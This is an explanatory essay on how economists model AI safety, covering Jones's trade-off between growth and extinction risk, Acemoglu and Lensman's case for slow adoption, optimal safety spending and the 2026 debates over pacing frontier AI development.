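# AI Safety and Alignment as a Research Challenge for Economists

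## What the agenda asks economists to study

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Computer scientists do most of the work on it. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) called on economists to contribute, and made AI safety one of nine "Grand Challenges" for the profession. Part of the challenge is to decide how much risk to accept, since AI may make people much richer but may also cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. The other part is to work out how to get AI to serve what society wants.

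The three economists define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the paper on his technology blog. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour, capital and other inputs. If it has grown by about 1 percent a year, AI counts as transformative once it raises that growth to 3 to 5 percent. The threshold measures only benefits, so a harmless system could pass it, while a very dangerous one, such as a system that helps someone build a pathogen, could add almost nothing to productivity.

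### The authors and the versions

Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, moved from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015 (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He is now on leave to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at the AI developer Anthropic (Buie-Moltz 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). In disclosure statements on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, Brynjolfsson lists industry among his lab's funders, and Agrawal lists technology shares and two board seats. These ties are relevant because several of the safety questions concern what AI companies will do if nobody makes them do otherwise.

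The agenda grew out of a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. In a November 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal thank the workshop's participants for their suggestions. The NBER issued a revised version as a working paper in September 2025, and the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a ten-page version in November 2026.

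The nine challenges are growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the concentration of decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength as an instrument of foreign policy), the flow of information, AI safety, human well-being, and the transition from today's economy to one transformed by AI. The 2024 draft had sixteen questions under eight headings, and its authors treated the transition as part of all of them rather than as a separate challenge. By 2025 the agenda had twenty-one questions under nine headings. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary reprinted all of them in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*.

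The two main safety questions barely changed between the versions, but one edit matters. In 2024 the economists asked about potentially existential risks, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent. In 2025 they asked about "catastrophic and existential risks", which also includes disasters that kill a great many people but leave survivors to rebuild. An economist would model those disasters differently from extinction.

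### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The first main question is how to balance the economic benefits of transformative AI against those risks. Economists need to measure wealth and death in the same unit, and they usually do this with the value of a statistical life. Suppose a roofer accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year in return for $1,000 more in pay. Ten thousand such roofers together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is about the figure that US policy uses. This figure reflects the pay people accept for small changes in risk, not certain death. Whether it still applies when the whole population faces the risk together is one of the harder problems in this literature.

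In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues break the question into parts. They ask how large the gains in productivity, innovation and output are, and how to model the chance of an existential disaster. They also ask what framework can cover both near-infinite growth and extinction, and when it is rational to press on with AI, slow down or stop. They credit the growth economist Charles Jones with analysing this trade-off in 2024, and note his suggestion that the calculation should include the lives AI might lengthen as well as those it might end.

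This leaves open who does the balancing. Economists usually answer with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's costs and benefits. If four flatmates split the heating bill equally, each pays only a quarter of the cost of turning up the heating, so each turns it up too readily. A planner for the flat would weigh the whole cost against everyone's comfort and choose a lower temperature. No such planner exists for AI, but the idea is useful as a benchmark. Economists can work out what the planner would choose and compare it with what companies and governments will choose.

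### Aligning AI with whose preferences?

The second main question is what economists can contribute to aligning transformative AI with social preferences and welfare. The agenda's case rests partly on economists' long experience with the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when theirs differ and you cannot observe everything they do. A car owner who knows nothing about engines has this problem with a mechanic, who can recommend a repair the car does not need. Whether an AI system is enough like the mechanic for the theory to apply is disputed.

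Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a survey of his own research, went further than the agenda does. He called work on keeping AI aligned with human values one of the highest-value research priorities there is, and thought economists "uniquely positioned" to turn concepts from the social sciences into frameworks that could guide it. He asserts this more than he argues it, though he does point to a 2022 chapter, written with Balwit, called *Aligned with Whom?*

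An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm everyone else, so solving the owner's problem does not necessarily solve society's. Solving society's problem also requires someone to say what society prefers. In the draft, the three economists ask how to extend social welfare functions, which are rules for turning the well-being of many people into a single ranking of outcomes, to cover alignment. They also ask what economic tools could help with preference aggregation (combining many people's preferences into one) and with value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value.

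Aggregating preferences is hard even in small cases. Suppose three people must choose whether an AI assistant should answer medical questions fully, answer them with warnings, or refuse to answer them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Refuse |
| Person 2 | Answer with warnings | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Person 3 | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with warnings |

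Two of the three prefer full answers to warnings, two prefer warnings to refusal, and two prefer refusal to full answers, so majority voting produces a cycle. The group has no consistent ranking even though each person does, and learning more about the individuals will not tell the assistant what the group wants. Economists have studied such cycles since Condorcet described them in the eighteenth century. They can identify which voting rules avoid cycles and what each rule gives up to do so. This is a useful contribution, though less reassuring than a formula for social preferences would be.

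### What safety costs, and who pays for it

Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the 2025 paper lists four narrower questions about money and incentives: how the costs of safety and alignment compare with their economic benefits, what incentives developers have to build safe and aligned systems, how better incentives could lead them to put society's goals first, and how market mechanisms can help. The 2024 draft also includes a question that comes before all of these, which is how to define and measure safety in economic terms.

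The question about the cost of safety improved between versions. In 2024 the economists proposed comparing the cost of safety with the benefits of developing AI. That comparison shows whether AI is still worth building after paying for safety, but not how much to spend on safety. Deciding how much to spend requires knowing what an extra dollar of safety work buys. The 2025 wording is much closer to that question because it compares the costs of safety with its benefits.

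The draft's main argument about incentives is that someone who gains by being first to a new capability has reason to put speed ahead of safety, because the danger is spread over many more people than the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this pattern among researchers inside a lab, who may see faster progress as good for their careers, among labs within a country, which compete to ship more powerful systems first, and among countries, which try to outdo one another. They write that, at worst, such races could cause an existential disaster.

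They call this a classic externality. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. A driver who joins a motorway at rush hour puts up with her own delay, but she also slows every car behind her, and she has no reason to count that. A lab deciding whether to skip a month of safety testing is in a similar position. Let G be the lab's gain from releasing early, p the increase in the chance of an accident, L the total loss if the accident happens, and s the share of that loss that falls on the lab. The lab releases early if

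$$G > s\,p\,L$$

whereas a social planner, if nobody but the lab gained from the early release, would allow it only if

$$G > p\,L.$$

Suppose a lab would gain $1 billion by releasing an AI system before it finishes testing, but doing so would raise the chance of an accident by half a percentage point. The accident would cost the world $1 trillion, of which the lab would bear 1 percent. The expected loss is then $5 billion for the world, but only $50 million of that falls on the lab. The lab therefore releases early, leaving the world $4 billion worse off on average. The textbook remedy is to "internalise" the externality, which means making the lab pay for the harm it imposes on others. A $4.95 billion charge for releasing early would bring the lab's expected loss to the full $5 billion, so it would finish testing first.

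If the early lab only wins customers its rival would have served a month later, much of G is a transfer from the rival. Society then gains less than the lab does, which strengthens the case against racing. But users also benefit from better AI, usually by more than they pay for it, and the three economists mention positive externalities alongside negative ones. A planner would add the users' gains to the left-hand side, so labs could in principle be moving too slowly. The existence of an externality therefore does not settle how fast labs should go. That depends mostly on the sizes of p and L, which nobody knows.

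"Classic" also fits some levels of the race better than others. A lab's managers can change what earns a researcher promotion. A government can tax labs or make them liable for damage, although liability does nothing about extinction because no one would be left to sue. No authority could levy such a tax across countries, and economists have had far less success at that level.

### What the authors did next

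The three economists organised a workshop at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, according to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). Brynjolfsson asked the participants to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists and work out what that would mean for their own fields. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three edited the sixteen resulting studies into a book, which the University of Chicago Press published in 2026.

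Only the last of the sixteen chapters is about existential risk, and in it Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing that risk. In their introduction to the book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*) write that other chapters make his analysis more credible, because those on market concentration, centralised decision-making and the decay of the information ecosystem all suggest ways for AI to go catastrophically wrong. This is a stretch. Those harms are serious, but Jones's estimate concerns the risk that everyone dies, and a monopoly in AI services is not a way for that to happen.

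On July 13, 2026, the same three and Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR released a public statement titled "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

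Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reprints the statement's three short paragraphs in full. The signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement. They do not mention catastrophe, extinction or alignment, though the authors had included these among the nine challenges less than a year before. The omission probably reflects coalition-building more than a change of mind. Axios observes that the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague".

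Even so, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to it, saying that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". His objection applies to safety policy as much as to jobs. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Korinek argues in the press release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cochrane's argument is the stronger one where mistakes are reversible, since a government can respond to lost jobs after seeing which jobs go, but it is much weaker for extinction, which can't be reversed.

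The authors have continued to focus mostly on growth and work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030. In its extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model projects GDP, wages, unemployment, labour's share of income and movement between jobs, but not the probability of catastrophe.

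Professional incentives may discourage economists from studying existential catastrophe. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers that borrows some of its open questions from the agenda, suggests that microeconomic papers on the subject would probably be hard to publish. Economists like to study trade-offs, in which getting a little more of one thing means giving up a little of another, but an existential catastrophe is what they call a corner solution, an outcome at the very edge of what is possible. The guide gives this as a reason to expect that the questions are neglected.

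## How much extinction risk to accept, and how fast to develop AI

Although extinction itself may be a corner solution, a society can accept a slightly higher or lower probability of it, so economists can study that choice as a trade-off. Charles Jones took this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

### When to switch the AI off

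Jones imagines an AI that can be switched on or off. While it is on, consumption per person grows at a rate g, say 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year it is on, there is also a probability δ that everyone dies. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger, so a social planner only has to choose how long to leave it on.

Suppose the planner is considering one more year. The benefit is a permanent 10 percent rise in consumption. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, and to compare the two Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

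$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into money, and dividing by c converts the money into years of consumption. The $10 million value of a statistical life, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, comes to $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so v is about 6 today.

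Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. With δ at 1 percent, the cost is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. The planner stops when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

which in this case means when v reaches 10. With δ at 2 percent the cost is already 12 percent of consumption, and the planner never turns the AI on.

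How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Consumption, c, is set to 1 today. With log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of human extinction along the way. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. The planner switches AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

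Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", so his results should not be read as forecasts. They are useful because they show how sensitive any recommendation is to the assumed risk. Raising the yearly risk by one percentage point, far less than the range over which experts disagree, changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, that person would run the AI, while the average American would leave it off. Everyone shares the extinction risk, so one of them has to accept the other's choice.

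### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption brings a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adopts AI if the chance of extinction is below these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
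|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the second column, where γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Utility is 7 − 1/c, so a year of life today is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Risking 6 units to get 7 makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the cutoff is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

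Log utility has no ceiling, so a planner who uses it would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is part of his reason for favouring γ above 1, where utility does have a ceiling. Tom Houlden raises an objection to that ceiling in a post extending the model for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, and credits it to the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought today's medicines. If new products keep raising the ceiling, a calculation based on today's ceiling understates what AI could offer.

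The results in the last two columns are far less cautious because they assume that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling limits the benefit of more consumption but not of more years of life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as existential risk. On his assumptions, the longer lives alone would justify a 25 percent risk.

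Giving more weight to the future increases the effect of longer lives on the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the infinite-consumption case, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls to 3.1 percent without longer lives, because there is more future to lose. With longer lives, it rises to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

A 91 percent cutoff is itself a reason to doubt the set-up, which makes at least two questionable assumptions. First, the planner counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones points out that many people reject this equivalence, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Second, the planner can only choose between AI now and AI never. If a safer system could deliver the same cures ten years later, going ahead now would gain ten years of better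 medicine rather than a permanent doubling of lifespans.

In the same model, with γ = 2, 10 percent growth and halved mortality, postponing AI by a year reduces the value of the future by about 0.65 percent, so the planner should wait if the year cuts the chance of extinction by more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. If AI does not lengthen lives, the threshold falls to a fifth of a percentage point. Even a planner who would accept a 29 percent risk of extinction rather than give up AI forever should be willing to wait for a modest improvement in safety.

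### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the best economic case for going slowly. It studies a new technology that can spread through every sector of the economy but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so holding back adoption in most sectors lets society learn about the risk while it has less to lose.

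Let Q_N and Q_O be the output a sector would get from the new and the old technology, and let d be the damage after a disaster as a multiple of Q_N. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the planner adopts the new one when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the present value of what a sector that cannot switch back loses, where ρ is the discount rate and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

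Faster growth in the new technology can call for slower adoption, and the last term in the bracket shows why. Damage grows with capability, so being stuck with a fast-improving technology is worse than being stuck with a slow-improving one. Delay also forgoes a smaller share of the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent and, if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it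 grows at 3.8 percent.

The second figure depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the 4 percent discount rate. Damage that starts at a dollar a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $500 at 3.8 percent growth, but only $71 at 2.6 percent. The paradox also disappears when damages are small enough that the new technology still produces more than it destroys after a disaster. In that case, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's result therefore applies to technologies whose worst-case damage exceeds their output, and people who worry about AI believe it is one of them.

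Companies would adopt too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. In the paper's example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax tailored to each sector would fix both problems, while a uniform tax would delay everyone without changing the order. If tailored taxes are impractical, the government can still improve on doing nothing by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

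Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to building AI rather than using it. The model assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the result favours slow deployment but doesn't address whether research should be slow. It also assumes that society learns simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning may require use, in which case some early experimentation could be worthwhile.

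### Getting through the dangerous period faster

In Jones's model, society is safe if it switches AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stopping may not be safe in the real world. If any risky technology already exists, a society that stops developing has to live with it indefinitely. With a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 percent, and it keeps shrinking after that.

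The simplest argument for speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version is that faster development means less time at each level of technology. Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get from today's technology to one that makes it safe, and faces a 0.2 percent risk in each of those years. The total risk is about 18 percent, and getting there in 50 years cuts it to under 10 percent.

In another 2024 abstract, Aschenbrenner and Trammell explain that growth also makes a society willing to give up more consumption for safety, because each extra dollar of consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect. The same effect makes Jones's planner stop, but that planner can gain safety only by switching AI off, while theirs can spend money on safety and keep growing. Yearly risk then rises before it falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the idea that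 inequality or pollution rises and then falls as countries grow rich. Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2020 draft that we may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

The argument has conditions, and AI may fail several of them:

- The acceleration has to be neutral between sectors, so that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Faster AI capabilities with unchanged safety research would not qualify.
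- For the wealth effect, governments have to spend on safety roughly as a planner would. Growing rich does not help if nobody buys the protection.
- The danger has to build up with time. If each new generation of AI carries its own one-off chance of disaster, going through the generations faster does nothing to reduce the total.
- Safety spending has to be able to keep up. The 2020 draft allows that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

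Even when the conditions hold, faster growth reduces total risk only up to a point. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk until it reaches that rate, after which society again faces Jones's trade-off between more consumption and more risk.

### What a pause has to buy

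Houlden brings Jones's model closer to the actual debate by letting the economy grow at 2 percent a year when AI is off. With γ close to 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the optimal time to run AI drops from 37 years to 15, because AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10 and extinction would destroy a future that would have improved even without AI.

Houlden then adds a six-month pause, during which safety work cuts the yearly risk of running AI from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. AI growth is 30 percent a year in this exercise, so waiting means giving up a lot of growth. The pause makes society worse off in most cases. It helps only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case it adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future, while the losses elsewhere are around 0.4 percent.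 A planner with a high γ runs the AI only briefly anyway, and so gains little from a lower yearly risk.

A six-month pause may be the wrong length. Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. The original code sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. Houlden reported the error in August 2025, and the corrected code shows that some pause is optimal in cases the first results got wrong. This strengthens the case for pausing, though that case still depends on an assumed rate of safety progress. As Houlden says, a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make the eventual system safer.

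### Where the models disagree

| | If society holds AI back | What waiting achieves | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | The danger ends | Nothing | Everyone dies |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | AI keeps improving, unused | Information about the risk | Lasting damage in some sectors |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing dangers continue | More exposure to those dangers | Existential catastrophe |
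| Houlden | Ordinary growth continues | A safer AI, by assumption | Everyone dies |

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A government could speed up vaccines and defences against cyberattacks, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, while holding back the most dangerous uses of AI, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. The main question is whether a year of waiting lowers the risk from AI enough to outweigh prolonging other risks and delaying benefits, and no one has measured this. Economists give the value of γ more attention because they have studied it for decades, but the productivity of safety research probably matters more once delay is an option.

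### The 2026 dispute over pacing

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories want mechanisms for future coordination and do not ask anyone to slow down now. An economist would call the ability to slow down an option, which is valuable if you might later learn that the risk is high, even if you would not slow down today. The models above leave out what it takes to create this option because their planners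 can already stop at any time.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued in September that companies should slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than efforts to control it. If he is right, the acceleration is not neutral in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. On this view, learning requires capable systems to study, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model it only takes time.

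*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the view of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The δ in Jones's model works much like that fixed probability, and Jones lists safety investment among the things he left out. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

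The wait would provide less time than Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development followed by an attempt at an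 international deal.

However, a short delay also sacrifices little. By the calculation from Jones's second model above, a four-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about a fifth of a percentage point, even if AI doubles lifespans. Lifland objects that four months won't be enough to make AI safe, but a delay could be worthwhile without achieving that.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). This means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks had already said in September that fears about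 AI were "becoming a panic", as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported. He wanted the labs to slow down on their own if they were worried, and preferred product liability to government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, but it fits some parts of the plan better than others. Large labs can afford mandatory audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small labs can. A waiting period for much more capable models would mainly restrict the companies that have such models, so it would tend to help their rivals catch up. A rule can also benefit incumbents and still be worth the delay.

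Sacks's alternative is weakest on extinction, because liability cannot deter it. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a lab can slow down a little on its own, but the letter's signatories say every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to.

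## How much to spend on safety, and why competitors may spend less

Society can reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development or by paying for safety work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what share of GDP society should spend each year on making it safer. In most of the cases he considers, the answer is at least 1 percent, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

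### Jones's formula

In Jones's model, people face a one-time chance of extinction some years from now and can spend part of their income on reducing it. They should keep spending until another dollar would do them as much good in consumption as in safety. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, they reach that point when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}$$

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in the risk when everyone spends 1 percent more. The chance of extinction is δ, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing the usual $10 million by the $56,000 that an average American consumes each year gives a Ṽ of about 180. Jones takes 1 percent for the risk and 0.01 for effectiveness, and gets what he regards as a lower bound:

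$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

He puts question marks after the first two numbers. The third includes only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

The fuller version of the model depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. If the danger is ten years away, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, recommended spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

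Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

Zero is the right answer when the risk is small or money does little about it. Jones's rule of thumb is to spend nothing if

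$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of it, as a fraction of one year's GDP. In the baseline, this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3.

### A mistake in the units

These numbers are too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth 40 percent of one year's GDP.

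The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but safety spending in ten-year periods, so the benefit reflects ten years of spending but the cost only one. Putting both in ten-year periods reduces the value of life from 180 to 18, which has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that the best level of spending would be zero at a risk of 0.1 percent, so the corrected answer for the 1 percent baseline is also zero. Most of the 10 million runs would also come out at zero. The lower bound falls to 0.18 percent of GDP a year over ten years, or about $55 billion a year for the United States.

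The simulation figures reappear unchanged in Jones's slides from August 2025, and Gilson repeated the 8 percent average in January 2026. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases. With the units corrected, that claim holds only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than the draft assumes.

Jones cites a higher estimate from a 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In the corrected model, optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 percent, and zero if the risk is below about 2.4 percent. The case for very large spending therefore depends on how much weight the survey estimates deserve. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari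 of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that they deserve much, listing overconfidence and the framing of the questions among the possible biases.

### What safety spending buys

The smaller sum in Jones's slides, $100 billion or a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easier to defend, and he calls it straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, it is worth spending if it saves 10,000 Americans on average, which means cutting the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Jones's baseline assumption implies a cut of only 0.001 points, but it also implies that the first $100 billion achieves barely more than the next $100 billion. If the best safety projects are much better than the average one, spending $100 billion could easily be worthwhile even if spending 8 percent of GDP would not be.

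Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Safety work could even increase risk, a possibility Jones's model excludes. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

That post's title puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold ("OOM" means order of magnitude). The shortfall depends on the target as well as on current spending, so all the uncertainty above applies to it too. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but did not estimate current spending. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, because, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. If a lab delays a release by a month for testing,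 its lost revenue is arguably safety spending too. For comparison, Lashkari puts all AI investment in 2025 at about 1 percent of US GDP, and spending on climate mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and he accepts that the pandemic was short and that few people regard the 4 percent as the right amount.

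In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but identifies a bigger problem with the comparison with the pandemic. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

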